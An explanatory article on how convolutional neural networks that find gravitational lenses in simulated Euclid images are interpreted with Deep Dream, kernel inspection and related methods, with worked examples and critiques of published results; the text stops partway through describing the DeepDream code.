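# Deep Dream, Guided Grad-CAM and kernel inspection: what they show about image classifiers that find gravitational lenses

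## How does a neural network look for gravitational lenses?

A strong gravitational lens is a galaxy, or a cluster of galaxies, whose gravity bends the light of a more distant object so much that we see several images of it, often stretched into arcs or a ring. Astronomers use lenses to measure the mass of galaxies, including dark matter, and the expansion of the universe. Many of their searches now rely on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), programs that learn from labelled examples to score an image as "lens" or "non-lens". The score doesn't show which features of the image led to it. Wilde, Serjeant and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting gravitational lenses using machine learning*, trained two such networks, OU-66 and OU-200 (OU for the Open University), on simulated Euclid space telescope images, then investigated what the networks respond to. Their tools included Deep Dream, which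 alters an image to increase the network's response to it; Guided Grad-CAM, which marks the parts of an image that seem to have raised the score; and kernel inspection, which examines the small filters, or kernels, inside the network.

### What a lens looks like, and what looks like a lens

The galaxy in front is usually a massive elliptical: smooth, old and red. The source behind it is, in most known cases, a younger galaxy whose new stars make it blue. If the two line up almost exactly, the blue light arrives from every side of the red galaxy and forms an Einstein ring. A slight offset breaks the ring into a long arc on one side and a smaller counter-image on the other. For a simple model of the lens's mass, the angular radius of the ring is

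θ = 4π × (σ/c)² × (distance from lens to source) / (distance from observer to source),

where σ is the spread of speeds among the lens galaxy's stars and c is the speed of light. With σ at 250 km/s and a distance ratio of one half, θ comes to about 0.9 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). That is close to what the telescope delivers: Lines, Holloway and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A*, give 0.85 arcseconds as the typical Einstein radius of their candidates. The atmosphere blurs images from the ground by about one arcsecond, enough to smear such a ring into the galaxy inside it. Euclid's visible-light camera, VIS, has a blur of 0.16 arcseconds and pixels of 0.1, so the same ring is some 17 pixels across.

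Many ordinary galaxies look much like gravitational lenses. A face-on spiral has a bright central bulge with blue arms curving around it, and *Finding high-redshift strong lenses in DES using convolutional neural networks* (2018) reports that star-forming regions in those arms can strongly trigger a network's arc detection. Ring galaxies have a real ring of stars, and mergers throw out curved streams. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). AstroVink* (2026) lists spirals, ring galaxies and mergers as known causes of high false-positive rates. *HOLISMOKES -- XI* (2023) adds groups of bright galaxies, 5 to 10 arcseconds apart, whose arrangement mimics multiple images of one source. *The Strong Gravitational Lens Finding Challenge* (2018), which describes an open contest to classify 100,000 candidate objects, had already shown that irregular and ring-like face-on galaxies were the hardest to tell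 from lenses.

Some false positives look surprisingly unlike lenses. In *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). AgileLens* (2026), the objects that a CNN wrongly flagged included diffraction spikes (the spokes of light around bright stars) and isolated red ellipticals, which have no arc. A red centre alone may therefore raise the score somewhat. The types of false positive also vary between networks. In *The revolution in strong lensing discoveries from Euclid*, Lines, Li and colleagues (2025) found few spirals and rings among the mistakes of their best network, which had been trained on general galaxy shapes before it was trained on lenses. Its characteristic error was to flag an elliptical galaxy whose elongated neighbours happened to lie around it like arcs.

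### Why rarity makes the problem hard

The rarity of lenses depends on which galaxies are counted. In their 2025 overview, Lines and colleagues estimate about one lens in 10,000 massive galaxies, while the 2026 catalogue gives a rate of fewer than one in 1,000 observed galaxies. Euclid's first main data release holds about 900 million detected sources. Cuts on brightness and compactness left 68 million to search, and Lines and colleagues found 15,072 sure or probable lenses among them, about one for every 4,500 images.

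At such rates even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Acevedo Barroso, Clément and colleagues (2025), in *Searching for strong lensing by late-type galaxies in UNIONS*, work this out with Bayes' rule. Write *r* for the share of lenses that the network flags, *f* for the share of non-lenses that it flags by mistake, and *q* for the share of lenses on the sky. The purity of the flagged sample, meaning the fraction of it that really is lenses, is

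purity = r q / (r q + f (1 − q)).

Suppose the network finds every lens (r = 1), wrongly flags 1% of other galaxies (f = 0.01), and one galaxy in 10,000 is a lens. In a million galaxies, the network would flag all 100 lenses and 9,999 other galaxies, for a purity of about 1%. Raising purity to 50% would require a false-positive rate of about one in 10,000.

Real searches have had this problem. In *Strong lensing in UNIONS* (2021), a search of a northern sky survey with a committee of CNNs, human inspectors kept 133 likely or possible lenses, 1.4% of what the committee had selected. Among the rest, at least one inspector had marked 950 objects as spirals, 361 as rings and 238 as mergers. This comparison makes the networks look a little worse than they were, because the inspectors had to agree unanimously on a lens, while one vote was enough for the other labels. Still, people have to inspect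 whatever a network flags, and nobody inspects most of what it rejects, so a network can miss a whole class of lens without anyone noticing.

### One image's way through OU-200

OU-200's input is four pictures of the same patch of sky, about 20 arcseconds on a side. One comes from VIS, in a single broad visible band. The other three come from NISP, Euclid's near-infrared camera, in the Y, J and H bands. The VIS picture has 200 by 200 pixels. NISP's pixels are three times as wide, so its pictures have only 66 by 66. Wilde and colleagues resample them to 200 by 200, which adds pixels but no detail. They also rescale all brightnesses to between 0 and 1. The network therefore receives 4 × 200 × 200 = 160,000 numbers.

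A kernel in the first layer consists of 100 weights, a 5 by 5 grid for each of the four bands. The network places these grids over the same 5 by 5 patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the matching weight, sums the products and adds a constant. It then shifts the grids by one pixel and repeats. They fit in 196 positions in each direction, so the results form a 196 by 196 grid called the kernel's feature map. Because each band has its own weights, a kernel can respond to colour as well as shape. For instance, positive weights on the VIS pixels and negative ones on H give a high sum wherever the light is blue.

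The first layer has 50 kernels and so produces 50 feature maps. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces every negative value with zero. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block, which halves the width and height of each map. During training, a further step called dropout sets a random fifth of the values to zero so that the network does not depend too heavily on any one of them. The next layer applies its own kernels to these 50 maps, and each later layer takes the previous layer's maps as its input.

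| Convolutional layer of OU-200 | Kernels | Each feature map | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, each 5 × 5 | 196 × 196 | 98 × 98 |
| 2 | 40, each 5 × 5 | 94 × 94 | 47 × 47 |
| 3 | 30, each 3 × 3 | 45 × 45 | 22 × 22 |
| 4 | 20, each 3 × 3 | 20 × 20 | 10 × 10 |
| 5 | 20, each 3 × 3 | 8 × 8 | no pooling |
| 6 | 20, each 3 × 3 | 6 × 6 | no pooling |

(For layers 3 and 4 Wilde and colleagues list 40 and 30 kernels, but the output shapes and parameter counts that they print beside them only work with 30 and 20.)

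The final 20 feature maps are coarse, with only 6 by 6 cells each. Tracing the layers backwards shows that each cell depends on a patch of 116 by 116 input pixels, 11.6 arcseconds wide, which is large enough to contain an entire Einstein ring and its central galaxy. The patches of neighbouring cells are offset by only 16 pixels.

The 20 maps hold 720 numbers. A dense layer, in which every output depends on every input, turns them into 350, and a last dense layer turns those into two: a logit *a* for "lens" and a logit *b* for "non-lens". Softmax converts the logits into scores that add up to one:

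p(lens) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

The network classifies an image as a lens if its output is 0.5 or more. The first dense layer contains 252,350 of the network's 331,632 adjustable numbers, about three quarters. Inspecting the kernels therefore explains only part of how the network works, because much of the combining of their responses happens after the last kernel. The dense layer also has separate weights for each of the 36 positions, so an arc on the left of the image can count differently from one on the right.

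For OU-66, Wilde and colleagues instead shrink the VIS picture to match NISP, giving 66 by 66 pixels of 0.3 arcseconds each. A typical ring is only about six pixels across at this resolution. The network is deeper, with nine convolutional layers that all use 3 by 3 kernels, but it has fewer parameters, at 203,192. Its last convolution yields 30 feature maps of 4 by 4, which pooling reduces to 2 by 2 before the dense layers. Both designs adapt an earlier network by Davies, Serjeant and Bromley. Vincken, Lines and colleagues report in *Learning machine learning* (2026) that one of the five networks in the 2026 Euclid search started from weights of the 2022 work.

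### The gradient of a score with respect to a pixel

Deep Dream and Guided Grad-CAM both depend on the gradient of the lens logit *a* with respect to a pixel. Brightening one pixel in one band by a tiny amount ε, while leaving the other 159,999 numbers in the image unchanged, changes the logit by roughly *g* × ε, where *g* is the gradient. For example, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.02 if *g* = 2 and lowers it by the same amount if *g* = −2.

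Finding the gradient for every pixel in every band by trial would take 160,000 runs of the network. Backpropagation computes them all in a single backward pass, applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer from the output to the image. At a dense layer, the gradient for each input is the sum of the gradients for the outputs, each multiplied by the connecting weight. A ReLU leaves the gradient unchanged where its input was positive and sets it to zero where the input was negative. Max pooling passes the whole gradient to the largest of the four values. A convolution spreads the gradient back over the patch in proportion to the kernel's weights.

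Training uses the same backward pass to work out how to change the weights. The interpretation methods hold the weights fixed. Some change the image's pixels to raise the score, and others display the gradients as a picture.

A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so it can be close to zero all along an arc even if removing the whole arc would change the classification. The gradient also depends on which score is differentiated. For the softmax score *p*, it is p(1 − p) times the difference between the gradients of the two logits. That factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999, so the softmax gradient is almost zero for an image already classified as a near-certain lens, even where the logits would still respond strongly.

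### The simulated sky

Wilde and colleagues trained on simulations from the Bologna Lens Factory because Euclid had not yet launched and no other survey had its combination of size and image quality. They give two descriptions of the training set that are not quite consistent. In one, the training and test sets contain 100,000 images each, with about 72% lenses in the training set and 71% in the test set. In the other, they split a pool of 60,000 images into 45,000 for training, 3,000 for validation and 12,000 for an internal test, and reserved another 100,000 for the final evaluation.

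The network was trained for 250 passes through the data to minimise the cross-entropy. For a single image this is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct class, so it is near zero when the network is confident and right and large when it is confident and wrong. The two classes had different weights in the total to make up for the shortage of non-lenses. The first remedy, adding rotated and flipped copies of the non-lenses, had failed because the network learned to recognise the copies by the orientation of the telescope's blur.

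They also chose two outputs over one, so that the network would form a representation of non-lenses as well as of lenses. With two logits, later methods can target "more lens" and "more non-lens" separately. But the softmax score depends only on the difference between *a* and *b*, and training doesn't force the non-lens logit to represent anything beyond the absence of a lens.

The simulated images differ from the real sky in several ways. Nearly three quarters of them show lenses, compared with one in thousands in reality. None of the simulated arcs or rings is red, and there are no compound lenses, which are systems with two sets of strongly lensed images. *Using Convolutional Neural Networks to identify Gravitational Lenses in Astronomical images* (Davies, Serjeant and Bromley, 2019) compared an earlier batch of Bologna images with real lenses in COSMOS, a field observed by the Hubble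 telescope. It found that many of the simulated Einstein rings were unrealistically large and the simulated systems too faint. It is unclear whether the later batch shared these faults.

Newer training sets use more real telescope data. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine C* (2025) describes adding simulated arcs to Euclid's images of real galaxies, so that only the lensed light is artificial. For the 2026 search, the developers could also use real non-lenses that are easily mistaken for lenses. Vincken and colleagues count 2,578 spirals, 250 mergers and 61 ring galaxies among them. The small number of ring galaxies matters because a network needs enough examples of a type to learn to reject it.

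### How well the two networks did

Precision is the share of flagged images that are lenses, and recall is the share of lenses that the network flags. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is high only when both are high. Wilde and colleagues report the following results on the test images with the threshold at 0.5, except for the F1 row, which is calculated from their figures.

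| | OU-66 | OU-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Recall | 0.218 | 0.442 |
| F1, from the two rows above | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Fβ with β = 0.03 | 0.973 | 0.969 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.617 | 0.695 |
| Accuracy | 0.331 | 0.514 |

The abstract gives a very different impression, with F1 scores "between 0.83 and 0.91". This discrepancy appears in both the preprint and the version published in *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society*. The table is the better guide because its Fβ values follow from its precision and recall to the fourth decimal, the same recalls appear in a second table, and the body of the paper contains no F1 scores that would support the abstract. Perhaps the abstract's range belongs to a lower threshold. Even then, it would be weak evidence of good performance, because a program that called every image a lens would score 0.83 on a test set with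 71% lenses.

The authors' comment on β is also the wrong way round. They write that β = 0.03 puts more weight on recall than on precision. The formula is

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall),

and with β² = 0.0009 the first term in the denominator almost vanishes, recall cancels, and what remains is very nearly precision. *Lenses In VoicE (LIVE)* (2021) adopts almost the same value, β² = 0.001, expressly because a pure sample matters more than a complete one when lenses are so rare. This is why OU-66 comes out slightly ahead of OU-200 on Fβ although it finds half as many lenses.

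One discrepancy remains within the table. Given the precision and recall, the accuracies of both networks require a test set with 85% lenses, not the stated 71%. This does not affect recall, but it changes any estimate of how the networks would perform on the sky. OU-200 wrongly flagged 3.4% of the non-lenses if 71% is right, and 7.8% if 85% is right. Its precision of 0.97 depends heavily on the high proportion of lenses in the test set. At one lens per 10,000 galaxies, Bayes' rule gives one true lens among roughly 770 to 1,800 flagged objects.

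The area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on that mixture, is the chance that a randomly chosen lens scores higher than a randomly chosen non-lens. Guessing would give 0.5, so OU-200's 0.695 is modest. Unfamiliar data is not the whole explanation for the weak performance, since recall was only 0.38 for OU-66 and 0.40 for OU-200 even on the training images. These networks miss more than half of the simulated single lenses, including ones they trained on. A feature that appears in their kernels or saliency maps may therefore explain the lenses they find without being enough to find the rest.

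Recall doesn't show which lenses are missing, so the researchers looked inside the networks to find out which features they had learned to respond to, and whether they would systematically miss some kinds of lens. The test case was compound lenses, and OU-200 recovered more than half of the simulated ones, which was better than its training would suggest. The researchers' main worry was colour. Volunteers had already found a lens with a red source that an automated search designed for the usual blue sources would have missed. If a network has learned to look for a blue curve around a red centre instead of the geometry of lensing, lenses with red sources will be missing from the catalogues, which will skew the conclusions astronomers draw from them about distant galaxies.

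## What do the network's convolutional kernels respond to?

"Kernel inspection" can mean looking at a kernel's weights, looking at the feature map it produces for one image, searching a dataset for the images that activate it most, or generating an artificial image that activates it. Wilde and colleagues used the last two methods. The results of all four are easier to interpret for kernels in the first layer than for those in a deep one.

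| Procedure | In the first layer | In a deep layer |
|---|---|---|
| View the weights | Small grids over the pixels of each band, readable as an edge or a colour contrast | Hundreds of weights on other kernels' responses, with no direct link to light |
| View a feature map | A filtered copy of the image | A coarse grid that rarely resembles anything |
| Find the top images | Images that share a colour or a noise level | Recognisable objects, with no sign of which part of the image mattered |
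| Generate an image | A flat colour or a simple texture | A pattern that someone still has to interpret |

### An edge kernel at work

Take a 3 by 3 kernel for a single band, and a patch of sky that is dark on the left and bright on the right:

```
Kernel            Patch
-1  0  1          0.2  0.2  0.2  0.8  0.8  0.8
-1  0  1          0.2  0.2  0.2  0.8  0.8  0.8
-1  0  1          0.2  0.2  0.2  0.8  0.8  0.8
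```

The kernel fits over the patch in four positions. In the leftmost one, all nine pixels are 0.2, so the left column contributes −0.6, the right column contributes +0.6, and the sum is zero. One step to the right, the kernel's right column lies on bright pixels and the sum is 3 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.8. The next position also gives 1.8, and the last gives zero. The feature map is therefore 0, 1.8, 1.8, 0, which is nonzero only around the edge. A patch that is bright on the left gives −1.8 at its edge, which the ReLU turns into zero. This kernel picks out places where the light increases towards the right, whether they belong to an arc, a spiral arm or a star.

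The four grids of weights in a first-layer kernel of OU-200 can be printed as small pictures. Each second-layer kernel has 1,250 weights, 25 for each of 50 feature maps, and they multiply the outputs of the first-layer kernels instead of pixel values. Interpreting them requires knowing what all 50 first-layer kernels do. Interpreting a fourth-layer kernel requires tracing back through three earlier layers.

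Feature maps avoid this problem because they show a kernel's output directly. In *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding*, Jacobs, Glazebrook and colleagues (2022) displayed maps from networks trained to find lenses in the Dark Energy Survey. They found the early maps, which showed edges and patches of colour, too simple to explain much, and the later ones too abstract to interpret by eye. They judged that such maps contain "little or no quantitative information". This seems right, since a feature map shows that a kernel responded at some place in one image, whereas an astronomer wants to know how many faint or red lenses the search will miss.

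### The kernel activation value

Searching a dataset for a kernel's top images requires one number per image. Wilde and colleagues use the kernel activation value (KAV), which is the mean of all the cells in the kernel's feature map before the ReLU. It is a convenient summary, but it depends on the area of a response as much as on its strength. Suppose that a kernel produces these two maps for two different images:

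```
Small, strong response       Large, faint response
0  0  0  0                   1  1  1  1
0  8  0  0                   1  1  1  1
0  0  0  0                   1  1  1  1
0  0  0  0                   1  1  1  1
mean 0.5, maximum 8          mean 1, maximum 1
```

The image on the right ranks higher, although its strongest response is only an eighth as large as the other image's. Max pooling would reverse this order, because it passes the other image's strongest response, 8, to the next layer.

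Real objects differ in area much more than the ones in this example. An Einstein ring of typical size, drawn two pixels wide, covers about 36 of the 4,356 pixels in an OU-66 image, or less than 1%. A galaxy that fills the image can outrank it with about a hundredth of the response per pixel. So when large galaxies appear among a kernel's top images, the averaging may be part of the reason. Averaging is still a common choice. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) also averages each feature map to one number before measuring how selective units are for particular classes.

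### What Wilde and colleagues found

The researchers compared the images with high KAVs for each kernel and sorted them into groups. In the early layers, the groups reflect broad properties, such as the predominant colour or the presence of a large central galaxy. Deeper in the network, the groups include large rings, small blue rings, arcs and off-centre rings, and many differ mainly in where the lens lies. The researchers also generated an image for each displayed kernel by repeatedly changing the pixels to increase the kernel's response.

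The table lists the kernels they describe. They count ReLU, pooling and dropout steps as layers, so layer 4 is the second convolution in both networks. The patch width, calculated from the published architecture, is the width of the sky area that can influence one cell of the feature map.

| Kernel | Patch width (arcsec) | Top image | Generated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| OU-66, layer 0, kernel 6 | 0.9 | Mostly red galaxies | Solid red |
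| OU-66, layer 0, kernel 44 | 0.9 | Strong noise in the blue bands | Solid blue |
| OU-66, layer 4, kernel 33 | 2.4 | Strong noise in the blue bands | Blue noise |
| OU-66, layer 4, kernel 25 | 2.4 | Large spiral filling the image | Pink and green pixels |
| OU-66, layer 13, kernel 4 | 6.0 | Lens in the right third | Red, with a blue-green patch where the lens lies |
| OU-66, layer 17, kernel 1 | 9.0 | Lens in the left third | Red, with a blue-green patch where the lens lies |
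| OU-66, layer 17, kernel 11 | 9.0 | Lens in the bottom right corner | Red, with a blue-green patch where the lens lies |
| OU-66, layer 20, kernel 29 | 11.4 | Lens in the right third | Red, with a blue-green patch where the lens lies |
| OU-200, layer 4, kernel 29 | 1.4 | Pale blue-white central elliptical | Pale blue with little noise |
| OU-200, layer 8, kernel 1 | 2.4 | Red galaxies | Red, green and blue noise on black |
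| OU-200, layer 12, kernel 18 | 4.4 | Central Einstein ring | Not described (see below) |

These pictures combine the three near-infrared bands, with H as red, J as green and Y as blue, so a blue patch is relatively bright in Y, the shortest-wavelength band of the three. The pictures leave out the VIS band, although it shows arcs most sharply.

The two kinds of evidence agree that the first-layer kernels respond to colour, so that conclusion is safe. In OU-66, layer 4, kernel 25 more likely responds to a fine colour texture than to spirals, although its top image suggests a spiral detector. Each of its responses depends on a patch only 2.4 arcseconds wide, while a spiral that fills the image is about 20 arcseconds across, and the generated image contains no spiral. Large spirals would still raise the kernel's average response because they have a lot of this texture. Similarly, OU-200's layer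 4, kernel 29 probably responds to a pale blue colour rather than to elliptical galaxies as such.

The evidence for a ring kernel in OU-200 is unclear. Wilde and colleagues assign central Einstein rings to layer 12, kernel 18 in their section on top images, but in their section on generated images they describe layer 12, kernel 8, whose picture has horizontal ripples of green and red. The published version has the same mismatch. The network has both kernels, so the numbers alone don't show whether one is a misprint. If one is, the kernel that seemed to respond to rings has a generated image without a ring.

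### Can a kernel detect where the lens is?

The kernels that seem to respond to position are puzzling, because a convolution uses the same weights everywhere. Neither network pads its images at the borders, so each cell of a feature map depends only on its own patch of the image. If a lens moves to the right, the response also moves to the right in the feature map, with nearly the same strength. So, strictly speaking, no kernel in these networks can respond to "the right third of the image".

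The averaging probably produces the effect. If the edge kernel above slides over three identical rows of 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, which form a bright strip in the middle, its responses are 1.8, 0 and −1.8. The strip's rising edge gives the 1.8 and its falling edge gives the −1.8, so the mean is zero. If the strip is at the far right, the kernel fits over the rising edge but can't move far enough to pass over the falling one, so the responses are 0, 0 and 1.8, with a mean of 0.6. A strip at the far left gives a mean of −0.6. If images were ranked by KAV, this kernel's top images would all have something bright near the right border, and an observer might conclude that the kernel detects position.

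A deep kernel that responds to blue on the right of its patch and red on the left would do the same thing. This matters more in deep layers because their feature maps are small. OU-66's sixth convolution (layer 17) receives maps 12 cells wide, and the cancellation fails in the two outermost columns on each side, a third of that width.

The generated images match the top images, with the blue-green patch in the same place as the lens. This match would be weak confirmation if the procedure raised the same average, because blue light near one border would raise that average for the same reason. Comparing the feature map's maximum for one simulated lens at different positions would settle the question, but Wilde and colleagues report no such test.

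For all four deep OU-66 kernels, the generated image is blue-green on red. Wilde and colleagues take this as evidence that colour matters to the classification and that the network may miss lenses with red sources. The images do show that colour contrast still affects responses seven convolutions into the network, but not how it affects the class score. The dense layers may count a kernel's response for or against "lens", and a spiral galaxy with a red bulge and blue arms has the same contrast without being a lens.

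### From a few top images to "this kernel detects X"

OU-66 has 390 kernels and OU-200 has 180. Wilde and colleagues describe eight from OU-66 and three from OU-200, chosen to illustrate the groups. None of the eleven belongs to the last convolutional layer, whose output goes to the dense layers. The selection is reasonable for showing what kinds of response exist, but it doesn't show how common each kind is.

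Lenses make up about 72% of the training images, so a kernel's top five images would all show lenses by chance about one time in five.

The images that excite a kernel most show only the extreme end of its responses. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested how misleading this can be with AlexNet, a well-known early network for classifying photographs. Under an earlier method, a unit counted as an object detector if more than three quarters of the 60 images that excited it most showed the same thing. Gale and colleagues instead recorded responses to all 721,536 photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. The units that looked most selective missed many pictures of their supposed object, responded strongly to many other things, or both. One apparent butterfly detector's responses to butterfly pictures were spread over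 its whole range, and 5.8% of those pictures produced no response.

Gale and colleagues recommend scoring a unit like any other classifier, by its hit rate and false-alarm rate at a chosen threshold. This would be easy for the OU kernels because the simulations are labelled, but Wilde and colleagues don't report these rates. Without them, "responds to small blue rings" could mean that the kernel responds to nearly every small blue ring or to only a few.

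Even a consistent set of top images may be ambiguous. In an example from *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey of these methods, a unit excited by a picture of a bird on a branch may be responding to the bird or to the branch. The problem is severe in the lens simulations because none of their arcs is red, so a kernel that responds to blue light and a kernel that responds to curved shapes would share many top images. According to the survey, the nine strongest images may also show only one of several features that excite a unit. Generated images can help separate such features, but Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, found that people predict a feature map's response better from natural images (92% correct) than from generated ones (82%).

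Other methods help narrow down what a unit responds to. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) describes making about 5,000 copies of each top image, each with a different small part covered, to find which region caused the response. *Network Dissection* (2017) notes that people still have to interpret visualisations, and instead matches units to labelled concepts automatically. Gale and colleagues explain that the method counts the pixels with a given label, such as "lamp", where the unit also responds, then divides by the number of pixels that have the label, the response or both. A unit counts as a detector if this ratio is above 0.04, which is a low threshold. The method would suit lens simulations well, since a simulator can record exactly which pixels contain lensed light.

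Knowing what a kernel responds to does not show whether it affects the classification. To test that, researchers remove a unit, usually by setting its output to zero, and run the network again. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) did this in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing one unit reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell more for some classes than for others. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reviews such experiments and notes that the affected class is not always the one for which the unit had seemed selective.

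A lens finder has only two classes, so the useful comparison would be between kinds of lens. If a kernel matters for small blue rings, removing it should lower their scores more than those of long arcs. Wilde and colleagues did not try this. A null result wouldn't prove that the kernel is unused, because networks trained with dropout may still work without it.

### Combinations of units

A single kernel may also be the wrong thing to inspect, because a network can spread one concept over many units and use each unit for several concepts. For example, one unit might respond to a ring with strength 0.6 and to a dust lane (a dark band across a galaxy) with strength 0.8, while a second unit responds to the ring with 0.8 and to the dust lane with −0.6. The images that activate the first unit most strongly would be a mixture of rings and dust lanes. But the combination 0.6 × (first unit) + 0.8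 × (second unit) is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 for the ring and 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 for the dust lane.

A sparse autoencoder looks for such combinations without being given the concepts. It is a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's internal responses *x* as a sum,

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed direction (a particular combination of units) and each *f* states how strongly that direction is present in the image. There are more directions than units, but training allows only a few of the *f* values to differ from zero for any one image. This restriction makes it more likely that each direction corresponds to one concept.

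Wu and Walmsley (2025), in *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology*, applied the method to two networks that process Euclid images of galaxies. The first, Zoobot, learned from Galaxy Zoo volunteers' answers about the shapes of galaxies, and summarises each image in 640 numbers. The second learned without labels, by filling in images that were 90% hidden, and summarises each image in 384 numbers. The sparse autoencoder kept an average of 64 features active per image and arranged its features in nested groups to discourage broad concepts from splitting into narrow ones.

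For comparison they used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the directions along which the data vary most. They correlated each feature with every Galaxy Zoo answer and kept the strongest correlation, ignoring its sign. These are the averages:

| Features | Zoobot | Network trained without labels |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 from PCA | 0.618 | 0.455 |
| First 5 from the autoencoder | 0.402 | 0.589 |
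| First 64 from PCA | 0.176 | 0.434 |
| First 64 from the autoencoder | 0.296 | 0.523 |
| Random features | 0.041 | 0.007 |

For Zoobot, PCA's first few directions match the volunteers' categories best, but the autoencoder does better over 64 features. (The random values appear to have been calculated with a base-10 logarithm, but the formula requires the natural one. The natural logarithm gives 0.062 and 0.011, which doesn't change the comparison.) The autoencoder also found features that the Galaxy Zoo questions don't cover, including dust lanes in edge-on galaxies and ellipticals with bluer companions. A lens finder has to distinguish such companions from arcs, so the method could be useful for lens finding, although Wu and Walmsley did not study lenses.

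An average correlation of 0.3 is still modest. In the network trained without labels, many of the strongest matches were with image defects, such as saturated stars, rather than galaxy shapes. Wu and Walmsley acknowledge that some features are hard to interpret. They also illustrate each feature with its top ten images, so the doubts about judging a kernel by its strongest images apply to these combinations too.

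A recognisable feature does not necessarily control the output. Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, tested this on AION-1, a model trained on more than 200 million astronomical objects. AION-1 receives an image and a map, made by the survey's software, of the pixels that belong to detected objects. Shifting this map by 25 pixels, without changing the image, lowered the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness by 79%. Kendiukhov then added directions to the model's internal responses to see how much of this drop they would reverse. Directions from 15 sparse dictionaries, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, reversed between 26% and 75% of it, and changing only the random seed in training moved the result by up to 18 percentage points. Thirteen of the 15 did worse than a much simpler direction, the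 average response with the correct map minus the average with the shifted one. How accurately a dictionary reconstructed the model's responses did not predict how well its directions worked.

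## How does Deep Dream work, and what does it draw for a lens?

Deep Dream is a form of activation maximisation, the procedure used to make the kernel images described above. When it maximises the class score instead of one kernel's output, the finished image contains changes that moved the network's output towards "lens" or "non-lens".

Each step applies the same update,

x ← x + η∇S(x).

*x* stands for all the pixel values in the image, 160,000 for OU-200 and 17,424 for OU-66. *S* is the chosen response, ∇S contains its gradient with respect to each pixel, and η is the step size, or learning rate. Each step brightens pixels with a positive gradient and darkens those with a negative one, and the pixels with the largest gradients change most. The gradients depend on the image, so each step needs a new backward pass.

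### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels, *x₁* and *x₂*, and S = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂). While 2x₁ − x₂ is positive, the gradient of S is 2 for *x₁* and −1 for *x₂*. With η = 0.1, each step therefore adds 0.2 to *x₁* and subtracts 0.1 from *x₂*.

| | x₁ | x₂ | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Step 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Step 3 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

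The response rises by 0.5 each time, but the third step takes *x₁* above 1. The OU networks only receive brightnesses between 0 and 1, so no picture of the sky could contain that pixel. A common remedy is to clip the value back to 1, which gives *S* = 1.8. After two more steps, *x₁* = 1 and *x₂* = 0, where *S* is 2, the highest value possible within the range.

An image that starts at (0.2, 0.5) never changes. The value inside the ReLU is −0.1, so both the response and its gradient are zero, even though brightening *x₁* to 0.3 would give a positive response. A whole image rarely gets stuck like this in a real network, where thousands of ReLUs are active at once. But a feature whose ReLUs are all off at the start contributes no gradient, so it appears only if changes that strengthen other features also activate its ReLUs. This is one reason the starting image affects the result.

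### From single units to Deep Dream

Wilde and colleagues adapted most of their visualisation code from a collection by Utku Ozbulak. Its documentation, listed on ecosyste.ms as *Pytorch implementation of convolutional neural network visualization techniques*, cites Erhan, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2009) for images that excite a single filter and Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) for images that represent a class. The two methods differ mainly in the choice of *S*.

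*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a post on Google's research blog, describes starting from random pixels and adjusting them towards what a network classifies as a banana. This did not work well until the image was also required to have some statistics of natural pictures, such as neighbouring pixels with similar values. The resulting images could expose a flaw in what a network had learned. One network's dumbbells came with a weightlifter's arm attached, perhaps because its training pictures never showed a dumbbell without one. The lens simulations carry a similar risk. They contain no red arcs, so a blue arc in a generated image doesn't show whether the network needs the colour, the curve or both.

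Mordvintsev and colleagues then dropped the target class. They gave the network an ordinary photograph, picked a layer and changed the image to strengthen whatever that layer already responded to. If a cloud looked slightly like a bird, the first changes made it look more like one. This increased the response to birds and made the next changes stronger, until a detailed bird appeared. TensorFlow's tutorial still defines Deep Dream as a method for increasing a layer's activations.

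Two weeks after the first post, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *DeepDream*, released their code. The copy in notebook.community's *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* shows how it works:

1. Shrink the photograph three times, by a factor of 1.4 each time, and start with the smallest version. For a picture 1,024 pixels wide, that version is about 373 pixels wide.
2. Shift the image by a random amount, up to 32 pixels in each direction.
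3. Run the network up to the chosen layer and compute the gradient of the layer's total activity, measured by the sum of its squared activations.
4. Rescale the gradient so that the average pixel changes by 1.5 brightness levels out of 255, add it to the image, undo the shift and clip the result to the permitted range.
5. After ten such steps, enlarge the details that have appeared, add them to the next larger version of the photograph and continue from there.

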